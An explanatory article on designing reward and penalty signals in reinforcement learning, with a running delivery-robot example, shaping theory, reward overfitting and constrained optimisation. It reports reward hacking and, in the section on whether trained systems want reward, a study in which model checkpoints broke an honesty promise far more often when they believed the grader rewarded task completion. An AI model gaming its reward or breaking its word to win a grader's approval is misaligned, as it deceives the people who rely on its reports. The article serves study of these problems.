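# Reward and penalty signals in reinforcement learning when the objective is not fixed in advance

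## One number, two jobs: training signal and measure of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores of its behaviour. The system observes a situation, acts, observes what follows and acts again. At some or all of these steps it receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that its later behaviour earns more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and large language models this way.

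People who train a system with a reward usually also use that reward to show that the system has improved, by plotting it over time. This is harmless as long as the reward measures exactly what they want. Often it doesn't, because they left something out, hadn't decided what they wanted, or changed their minds during training. The reward may then rise because the system learned something nobody asked for, or drop suddenly only because somebody edited the formula.

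### The basic terms

A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and in modern systems it is usually a trained neural network. A penalty is a negative term in the reward, or a separate measure, for something the system should avoid. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. Engineers often give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. When outcomes depend on chance, they compare policies by expected return, the average over many attempts.

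Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return and the best achievable return on a given objective. The same policy can therefore have no regret on one reward and a lot on another.

The target objective is what the people responsible want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The training reward is the number the learner is trained to increase, which much of the literature calls the proxy. The performance measure is the score people use to judge the result, and it may or may not be the same formula as the training reward.

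Suppose a household buys a robot to carry parcels from the front door to the study. Route A takes 4 steps and breaks a vase. Route B takes 6 steps and makes noise by a bedroom. Route C takes 8 steps and does neither. The household would prefer C, but its first rule gives the robot points only for a delivery, 10 each time. The household then amends the rule three times.

| Version | Rule | Route A | Route B | Route C | Highest return |
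|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 for a delivery | 10 | 10 | 10 | all three |
| 1 | Version 0, minus 1 per step | 6 | 4 | 2 | A |
| 2 | Version 1, minus 5 for the vase | 1 | 4 | 2 | B |
| 3 | Version 2, minus 3 for the noise | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |

A robot that has learned Version 1 perfectly takes route A, with a return of 6 and a regret of 0. Under Version 3, the unchanged robot has a return of 1 and a regret of 1.

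### Stating, guiding, scoring

People use a reward to state what they want, to guide a learner towards it, and to score the result. The same reward can do one of these well and another poorly.

A reward that states an objective also ranks the policies below the best one. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) treats an objective as a ranking of all the policies available in an environment, with ties allowed. It does so because training often fails to reach the best policy, and a reward that ranks the others correctly is then more likely to give a useful signal than one that is right only about the best. Version 3 is right about the best route, but it ties A with B, which is wrong if the household minds a broken vase more than a disturbed sleeper. The error matters only if a locked door blocks route C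 and the agent has to choose between A and B.

A reward that measures success may still be a poor guide for learning. A robot that begins by wandering about may finish many attempts without a delivery and learn nothing from them. Engineers therefore sometimes add small rewards along the way, such as a point for each doorway on the path to the study, a practice called reward shaping. These points are meant to help the robot learn, but passing doorways has no value to the household, so a return that includes them overstates what the household got.

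For scoring, the household could reuse the training reward, count vases at the end of the month, or ask whoever sleeps in the bedroom. A metric can also be used as a training reward. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) recounts how researchers introduced BLEURT as a metric for generated text and later tried it as a reward.

### Can one number state any objective?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. If the goal is one fixed way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a reward of +1 when the action matches the wanted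 one and −1 otherwise is enough. However, a designer can only write this reward if they already know the right action in every situation.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took up a harder case, in which goals are preferences between whole histories of observations and actions, or between lotteries over such histories. They proved that a reward on single steps, suitably discounted, can reproduce the preferences if and only if these satisfy five axioms. Four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

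- Completeness: any two lotteries compare, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when one mixes both with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some mixture of the good and the bad is exactly as welcome as the middling one.

The fifth axiom, which is their own, concerns time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends on the step, but cannot change the preference in any other way.

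Ordinary instructions can break these axioms. Suppose the household cares only about speed and vases, and tells the robot to deliver as fast as it can while breaking a vase on no more than one trip in ten. Always taking A violates the limit, so always taking B is better. But if the robot takes B on nine trips in ten, A is better for the remaining trip, because it is faster and the limit allows it. The independence axiom forbids this reversal of preference between A and B.

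No vase penalty reproduces the instruction, either. If each step is penalised by 1, a vase penalty below 2 makes A best on every trip, a vase penalty above 2 makes B best on every trip, and at exactly 2 all mixtures of A and B tie. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such constrained objectives can also violate continuity. Objectives that penalise risk can violate the fifth axiom, but in that case including what has already happened in the description of the situation fixes the problem.

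Completeness may be the hardest axiom for real people to satisfy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must give up goals that cannot be compared or have no common scale. If a family refuses to say how many steps a grandmother's vase is worth, no reward of this kind can express their preference, yet Version 2 still values the vase at 5 steps.

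The theorem also covers the usual situation, in which a designer has the preferences and a separate machine does the learning. The designer may observe more than the learner does, as when a sleeper hears noise that a robot without a microphone can't detect. But the theorem cannot supply the preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds a reward from preferences satisfying the axioms, but when the household wrote Version 0, it had never weighed noise against steps, so its preferences failed the completeness axiom.

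Even when a suitable reward exists, its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every term of Version 3 by 100 raises route C's return to 200 but doesn't change the ranking of the routes. A return therefore carries very little information without the other returns possible under the same formula.

### Underspecified, misspecified, revised

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) gives formal definitions for deterministic environments, where each solution produces one trace (a sequence of states and actions). A stated objective is correctly specified if some optimal solution produces the wanted trace, and misspecified if none does. It is underspecified if other traces are also optimal.

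If route C is the wanted trace, Version 0 is both correctly specified and underspecified, because A and B are optimal as well as C. Versions 1 and 2 are misspecified. Version 3 is correctly specified and not underspecified. Being correctly specified is a weak condition under these definitions, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so counts as correct for any trace that the environment permits.

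Rani and colleagues also define the opposite fault. An objective is overspecified if it singles out the wanted trace but a smaller specification would too. If each term in the robot's formula counts as one entry, Version 3 is overspecified, because without the step cost the routes return 5, 7 and 10, and C still scores highest. The step cost would be needed in a house with a long quiet route and a short quiet one, to favour the short one. Whether an objective is overspecified therefore depends on the environment and the wanted behaviour.

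People also use "underspecified" more loosely, for an objective that leaves out something that matters. Version 1 is underspecified in that sense because it leaves out the vase. By the formal definition it is misspecified, because it has a single best route and that route is wrong. The narrower usage is worth keeping because the two faults look different in practice. Under Version 0, the robot's route depends on accidents, such as which way it first reached the study, so five training runs might well end on two or three different routes. Under Version 1, every successful run ends at the vase. Disagreement between runs can therefore hint that an objective is underspecified, but the objective may still be wrong when all the runs agree.

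Discounting can also break a tie. The table counts all rewards in full. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the 10 points of Version 0 are worth about 7.3 if they arrive on the fourth step, 5.9 on the sixth and 4.8 on the eighth, so the robot now has a reason to take route A. An engineer who thinks of the discount factor as a technical setting can therefore decide how the robot treats vases without meaning to.

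Specifying rewards correctly apparently does not require expertise. In a user study, Rani and colleagues found that people without AI training wrote and interpreted rewards about as accurately as goals (descriptions of a desired end state), although they strongly preferred working with goals. The tasks were simple, however, and the participants, unlike the household, knew what behaviour they were meant to specify.

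A revised objective is one that people change after they have begun to use it. Version 3 may have replaced Version 2 because the sleeper minded the noise all along and the formula had left that out. Or the bedroom may have been empty until a night-shift worker moved in last week, in which case the target objective itself has changed. Either way, a robot on route B drops from 4 points to 1 without changing its behavior. In the first case the old score of 4 was already too high when the household recorded it, but in the second it was fair at the time.

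### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the best-known warning about using one number as both the training signal and the measure of success. In its common wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

If the household had used Version 1 only to compare human couriers, who walk around vases and tread quietly out of habit, fewer steps really would have meant a better courier. A learner that maximises Version 1 has no such habits, and settles on the one route that combines a low step count with a broken vase. A robot that picks its route at random averages 4 points on Version 1 and about 1.33 on Version 3. After perfect training on Version 1, its score on that version rises by half to 6, while its value to the household, measured by Version 3, falls by a quarter to 1.

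Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve the target objective. It can happen without cunning, as it did with this robot, and many of the known failures of hand-written rewards are equally simple. The law does have exceptions. If the short route had been free of vases, training on Version 1 would have done no harm. The harm depends on whether some behaviour that people did not consider scores well but serves them badly, and a strong learner is good at finding such behaviour if it exists.

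### Does the trained system want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that even if training increases the reward a system receives, it doesn't follow that the trained system wants reward. In the methods he had in mind, a high reward causes the training algorithm to change the network's weights so that it more often takes similar actions in similar situations. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent the reward. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Pressing the button strengthens whatever computations led to the act, and those were presumably about trash. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses to get the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward, and he saw no strong reason to expect one by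 default.

Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it.

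In the comments under the essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a system would plausibly learn "complete the task" instead of "get reward" only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden applied this to systems that learn from human ratings, arguing that such a system can almost always do a little better by working out what the rater will score highly. This seems to me the most important reply here, because an incomplete reward does not perfectly match the task.

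In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without building a model of the world to plan with. Contributors to the forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* pointed out that other systems literally search for reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a second model called a reward model predicts how good each one is, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The Go program AlphaGo chose moves by simulating games ahead and favouring the moves with the best estimated outcomes, although much of each estimate came from a learned prediction of winning.

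An example in the same thread uses a policy-gradient method, the kind of method Turner discusses. A simple network learns to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. If the levers are swapped after training stops, the network keeps pulling the left one. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn to adapt if it receives its reward history and the levers are swapped often during training. After a few failures it switches levers, even with its weights frozen. The training method involves no planning, but it has produced a policy that follows the reward.

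Language models raise a further complication because they have been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise of honesty. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40%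 and 24%.

The gap thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned nothing about the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else, so Turner's claim about what systems primarily value remains open. A reward curve cannot settle the question, because a model that follows the grader and one that does the task earn the same score as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

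## Writing a first reward and a separate measure of success

Before training starts, the designer has to choose whether to train the learner on the measure of success itself or on a reward that is easier to learn from. Measures of success are often sparse, which means that most steps earn nothing. For example, a robot hand might be scored only on whether it catches a ball. A dense reward gives feedback along the way, such as for moving the hand closer to the ball.

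In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how, which favours sparse rewards. Few designers follow this advice, and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to the reward in one of their algorithms.

Sparse rewards can fail almost completely. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) trained pairs of simulated robot hands on ten tasks with success as the only reward, and the hands succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. With the best dense reward that a language model wrote for each task, the same training procedure raised the average to 91.8%.

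### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Extra rewards can change the task. Suppose the household measures success by Version 3 but adds 2 points whenever the robot passes a doorway. Stepping back and forth through one doorway now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point per step, so a robot that paces for long enough earns more than it would from any delivery. Similarly, when trainers rewarded an early bicycle-riding learner for progress towards a goal, it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again.

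Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the learner then receives an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ the discount factor. Moving to a state of higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back forfeits it. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

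[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ⋯

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on until only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the final state has a potential of zero, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

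For the delivery robot, we set γ = 1 and define the potential as minus the number of steps on the shortest path to the study. The potential is −4 at the front door and 0 in the study, so shaping adds 4 to every completed delivery. The Version 3 returns of 1, 1 and 2 become 5, 5 and 6. The robot now gets nothing extra for pacing through a doorway and still loses a point per step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor may make a worse policy look best. They traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses of the wrong form and gave methods for building potentials from distances or from subgoals, such as the robot's doorways.

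The guarantee is only that shaping preserves the best policy for the reward as written, so if the household shapes Version 1, the best route still goes through the vase. Shaping does not always speed up learning, because a potential that is high in a dead end will draw the robot there first. The potential where the attempt ends can also favour some routes over others. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 in the study, where the attempt ends, the leftover term 10γᵀ is worth 6.6 on route A, 5.3 on route B and 4.3 on route C, so the shaping favours the route through the vase.

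In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox adds that people often overlook the assumption that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. Modern systems use neural networks, in which changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

Many algorithms maintain Q-values, which estimate the return that will follow each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose Q-values start from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the potential-based shaping rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good. Experience can correct that guess, but not an ordinary doorway bonus, which is part of what the learner is trying to maximise.

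### The best training reward for a limited learner

Keeping the best policy unchanged is of limited use if the learner never finds that policy. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) therefore asked which training reward leads a given learner to the highest measured success. They call the measure of success "fitness" because they were interested in evolution, which favours reproduction but has given animals appetites for food and exploration.

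Suppose a learner A trains with a reward r, chosen from the set R_A of rewards it could use, in an environment drawn at random from some distribution. A fitness function F scores h, the complete history of A's interaction with that environment. The optimal reward is the r in R_A with the highest expected F(h). Because F also scores the early period, when A still performs poorly, a reward that speeds up learning can do well even if the policy that maximizes it isn't quite the best one for F.

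Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world, Hungry-Thirsty, which is a 6 × 6 grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. Eating works only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with 10% probability at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't directly increase it.

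They searched 3,240 rewards, each assigning one number to each combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn by Q-learning (a method that updates Q-values after every step) over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best reward penalised the agent by 0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for a step spent hungry and not thirsty, so in effect it rewarded drinking by reducing a penalty. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst, and success peaked when the difference between the two penalties was 0.04. Some rewards with a larger difference kept the agent free of thirst for far longer, but the agent stayed near the water and ate little.

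The simplest fitness-based reward, which gave the learner a positive number when it was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the reward had no negative values. Their learner's estimates all started close to zero, so a small penalty on ordinary steps would make the actions it had tried look worse than untried ones, leading it to explore.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues concluded in a fuller treatment, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that there is no sharp line between rewarding what matters and rewarding what only leads to it. Someone who saw only the best-performing reward function could reasonably suppose that its designers cared about thirst.

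### Rewards that fit only one learner

If the best reward depends on the learner, a designer who adjusts a reward until one learner does well may end up with a reward that suits only that learner. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings (such as the discount factor) and an environment. Let M be the measure of success, D₁ the contexts in which the designer tried the reward, and D a wider range of contexts. A reward r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists for which

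E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] and E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D].

In words, r₁ produces better policies than r₂ where the designer tried it, and worse policies across the wider range.

To see how common this is, they returned to Hungry-Thirsty, this time with attempts of 200 steps. They set aside rewards that plainly favoured standing at the water, which left 5,196, and trained ten Q-learning agents on each. They then repeated the training with a different discount factor or learning rate (how far each experience moves an estimate) and compared the two rankings of the rewards by measured success. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05.

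Ten runs cannot reliably distinguish rewards of nearly equal quality, and this alone lowers such correlations. The repeat runs are therefore stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues took the rewards with the largest differences and trained 1,000 new agents on each. One of these rewards gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its agents averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

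Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The rankings of 107 rewards under four algorithms were unrelated for four of the six pairs of algorithms, and the highest correlation was 0.25, between PPO and A2C. For both PPO and A2C, the best training reward of the 107 was the plain measure of success, so a dense reward isn't always an improvement.

The winning rewards show how little carries over:

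| State of the agent | Measure of success | Best found by Singh and colleagues, discount 0.99 | Best found by Booth and colleagues, discount 0.99 | Best found by Booth and colleagues, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

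Singh and colleagues found an incentive to drink, but the best reward at the same discount factor in the later study lacks it. The later search used a different set of values, without −0.01, and short attempts instead of one long life. These modest changes were apparently enough to alter which reward was best.

### How experts write rewards

Most designers work by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year, and 22 had refined their latest one this way. Fifteen had judged their attempts by plotting some performance metric. Six had plotted the return from the reward they were still changing, which can rise because the reward was edited, even if the agent does no better at the task.

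They also watched 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, work on Hungry-Thirsty for an hour. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, knowing that agents would be judged by time spent not hungry and that the ten best would earn their designers a $10 bonus. Every available algorithm could learn from that measure alone, yet 97% of the participants shaped their reward.

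Of the 30 final rewards, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, meaning that a policy optimal for the reward scored worse on the measure than the policy it should have matched. Most of these failures depended on the layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid when the two were in opposite corners.

The most common cause was rating each state by how good it seemed. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and being only hungry (0.3) was better than being only thirsty (−0.35). A learner adds up rewards over time, so ratings that sound sensible individually can lead to bad behavior. Here, the agent earns 0.3 a step for as long as it stays at the water, while a trip to the food usually ends with a thirsty walk back at −1 a step. The best policy for this reward is therefore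 to drink forever. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Rani and colleagues had found that people without AI training could write rewards about as accurately as goals, but participants in the two studies faced different tasks. Booth's participants had to write one reward that would work for every placement of food and water. Booth and colleagues take their result as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about what its author wants.

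The 68% figure for overfitting covers the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward these people had tried, and counted a final choice as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger on any of the three. Fifteen of the 22 met that test. The required margin is small, only 4 steps in every 200 over 5,000 attempts, and reaching it with one of the three algorithms was enough. The test also leaves out the algorithm the participant had used, so it doesn't show that the final reward was better with that algorithm. Some of the differences were still enormous. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

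### What this does to comparisons

Suppose a research team adjusts a reward until its own algorithm, X, learns well, and then trains a rival, Y, on the same reward. If Y does worse, it may be a weaker algorithm, or the team may just not have adjusted the reward for it. Ablation studies, in which researchers remove a component to see whether it was helping, have the same problem. Performance may fall because the component was useful or because the team had fitted the reward to the version that contained it.

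A separate measure can't remove this handicap, but it shows what each policy achieved. Booth and colleagues note that the unfairness is worse because people often use the reward as the measure of success too. Suppose the household trains one robot with the distance-based potential and another without it. The first settles on route A and gets a return of 5, and the second settles on route C and gets 2. Under Version 3 alone, the first scores 1 and the second scores 2.

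Some published work on self-driving cars fails to keep the two apart. According to Knox, 13 of 19 papers that he and his co-authors reviewed used shaping. They examined eight of those closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. Three reported performance as accumulated reward.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one as part of the problem and one as a setting of the learning algorithm that each team may tune. Knox suggests plotting the return from each during training. If the return from the tuned reward rises while the other stays flat, the learner is collecting shaping bonuses without improving at the task.

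*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, by Yu, Wu and Ke, separates the two more thoroughly. The designer writes pass-fail tests that define success and indicative tests that return numbers for guidance. For the robot, the pass-fail tests might be that the parcel arrives, the vase stays intact and the sleeper hears nothing, and the step count might be an indicative test. The system compares pairs of attempts, giving priority to the pass-fail tests, and learns a reward from the comparisons. This method matched or beat hand-written rewards on a standard set of simulated control tasks. The definition of success doesn't depend on the learned reward, but the designer still has to think to include a test for the sleeper.

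### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for the trial and error. In ARBO, a recent system by Li and colleagues, a language-model agent reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several candidate rewards as programs. A separate process trains a policy on each candidate, scores the policy with a fixed acceptance metric such as success rate, and records the score, how each reward term changed during training, and any error messages. The agent uses this record to write the next batch, but it cannot run the scoring process or alter the record.

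This is the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues with a language model doing the search, and the reward is properly separate from the measure of success. ARBO averaged 91.8% success on the ten robot-hand tasks, compared with 79.2% for the best of five rival search methods. Each search used one learning algorithm with fixed settings, so the results don't show whether the winning rewards would work well with another algorithm.

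Even with a separate success metric, the search can inflate the reported score. The reported figure for each task is the highest score among up to 128 candidates, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 128 rewards all produce robots with a true success rate of 50%, and a tester gives each robot 100 attempts. Chance alone will typically spread the results by about 5 percentage points either way, and the best of the 128 can be expected to score about 63%. Retesting the winner would give about 50%.

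Booth's data appear to contain a real case. One reward stood out because it scored 232,055 with DDQN and almost nothing with A2C. When Booth and colleagues ran that comparison 30 more times, DDQN averaged about 139,000, based on the midpoint of the range they give. The algorithms still differed, but by much less, as expected for a case picked for being extreme.

Li and colleagues' protocol could produce the same effect. They ran all their searches with one random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training) and retrained the winners on five other seeds only for the training curves in an appendix. In a power-grid task, the search chose its winner by the score on 16 scenarios, and they reported that same score as the result, although they describe the scenarios as held out. In a traffic-signal task, each candidate's score was its best from 40 training episodes, and the search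 then picked the candidate with the best score.

None of this could plausibly explain the gap between 1.4% and 91.8%. The rival methods had the same number of attempts, so selection raised their scores too, and ARBO's candidates were better on average as well as at the top. Smaller differences are less reliable, such as the one between ARBO and one rival on a cup-swinging task (99.4% against 98.4%).

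Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, handled selection more carefully in a neighbouring field, where a language model writes scoring formulas to guide a search through combinations. They judged each formula by the solutions it led to, re-scored the formulas on a separate set of problems, and froze a small group of them before applying these to new problems. Because the re-scoring was also used to select formulas, its scores still slightly overstate their quality, but the new problems played no part in the selection.

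Testing on fresh seeds and fresh problems corrects for luck but not for a metric that leaves something out, because a search over rewards also optimises the metric, though less directly than training would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can score well through unnatural movements that their text-only records don't show. If the household used Version 2 as its acceptance metric, the search would favour rewards that led the robot along route B, past the bedroom. Fresh deliveries would score 4 every time, and only a judge who had no part in the selection, such as the person trying to sleep in the bedroom, would tell the household about the noise.

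## Adding penalties for what the reward leaves out

When somebody finds the broken vase, the household learns of a harm that its reward left out. It can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, as Version 2 does with 5 points for the vase. It can also leave the reward alone, count broken vases separately and limit the count. Neither method covers a harm that nobody has thought of, so researchers have also tried to write a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings.

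### A price or a limit

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost and a limit. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the task is to

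maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Under Version 1, routes A, B and C return 6, 4 and 2. Let the cost be the number of vases broken per trip, which is 1 on route A and 0 on the others. As before, a fixed vase penalty above 2 moves the robot from A to B. The instruction to break a vase on no more than one trip in ten instead sets a limit of d = 0.1. A robot that takes A on a fraction p of its trips and B on the rest has an average return of 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p and breaks an average of p vases per trip. Its highest return within the limit is 4.2, which it gets by taking A on one trip in ten.

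The right vase penalty depends on the rest of the reward. If the household doubles the penalty for each step, A and B return 2 and −2, and a vase penalty of 3 no longer protects the vase. The limit still allows a broken vase on one trip in ten. But a limit also permits harm that would be easy to avoid. With the original step penalty, this robot breaks a vase on every tenth trip to save two steps, while any fixed vase penalty above 2 would protect every vase.

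### Finding the price behind a limit

Many algorithms for constrained problems turn the limit back into a price and adjust the price during training. They work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier that makes it as small as possible. For any given λ, the term λd is a constant, so finding the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of each step. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so a small move downhill gives the update rule

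λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a positive step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. It cannot drop below zero, because a negative price would reward breakages. Each round therefore starts with training on r − λc. The engineer then measures how many vases the new policy breaks and updates λ, which changes the reward for the next round.

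For the robot, the highest value of L at a given λ is max(6 − λ, 4) + 0.1λ. This is 6 at λ = 0, 5.1 at λ = 1, 4.2 at λ = 2 and 4.3 at λ = 3. The minimum is at λ = 2, where it equals the best return within the limit. This value of λ is also the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is relaxed. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the best return from 4.2 to 4.4, or 2 points per extra breakage. By setting this limit, the family has in effect valued the grandmother's vase at two steps, even though it refused to say how many steps the vase was worth.

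Even the right multiplier doesn't determine the right policy, because when the multiplier is exactly 2, every mixture of A and B has the same combined return, 4. The one-in-ten mixture comes from the limit, which the combined reward r − 2c doesn't include.

The update rule deals with this by moving λ up and down. Suppose that λ starts at 0, that η is 0.3, and that the robot learns the best route for the current λ before each update. The robot takes A for eight rounds, and λ climbs by 0.27 a round to 2.16. It then takes B for six rounds, and λ falls by 0.03 a round to 1.98. One round on A lifts λ to 2.25, nine rounds on B bring it back to 1.98, and this cycle of ten repeats until training ends. The average over a cycle is exactly the mixture required, though no single policy produces it. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that always breaks the vase or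 never does. To get the mixture, the engineer has to save policies from several rounds and pick one at random for each trip. The robot also exceeds the limit early in training, since it takes A in nine of the first 24 rounds.

Changes in λ also make the training curve hard to read. During the first eight rounds, the robot never changes its route, but its return on r − λc falls from 6 to 4.11 because λ rises. Plotting the original return and the cost separately shows that they stay at 6 and 1.

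### Fixed penalties in recent systems

*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) measured how a fixed penalty for severe toxic reactions affects dose recommendations and patient safety. A phase I trial looks for the highest dose of a drug that patients can tolerate. In simulated trials, a policy learned to assign doses and recommend one, with a penalty weight of 0.05. Averaged over five seeds, it recommended the right dose 56.1% of the time, with about 6.5 severe reactions per trial and an unsafe-patient fraction of 17.7%. Two versions without the penalty recommended the right dose 59.5% and 60.5% of the time, but with 9.1 to 9.8 severe reactions per trial and an unsafe-patient fraction of 32% to 36%.

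Judged by accuracy alone, the penalty would seem to have made the system worse. A doctor also could not have worked out the 17.7% from the weight of 0.05. With a limit, the doctor would instead name an acceptable fraction, and the algorithm would search for the weight that meets it.

A penalty also needs to be paired with a reward. In experiments with penalties on the steps an agent takes towards a result, *RLVP* (2026) found that training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero on every seed, because an agent that does nothing useful can still avoid every violation. A delivery robot with only a vase penalty could likewise maximize its return by standing at the front door. The paper recommends keeping the reward for the outcome and adding credit for meeting a requirement, since the agent learns only what to avoid from a penalty. Without that credit, learning was slower and less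 stable.

Some fixed penalties apply only beyond an allowance. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on Xiaomi's language model, describes a deduction for long answers that applies only to successful attempts. The deduction starts when an answer exceeds a reference length by more than a set tolerance, and it grows up to a maximum. The tolerance works a little like a limit, but the designers still decide in advance how heavily to penalize the excess length.

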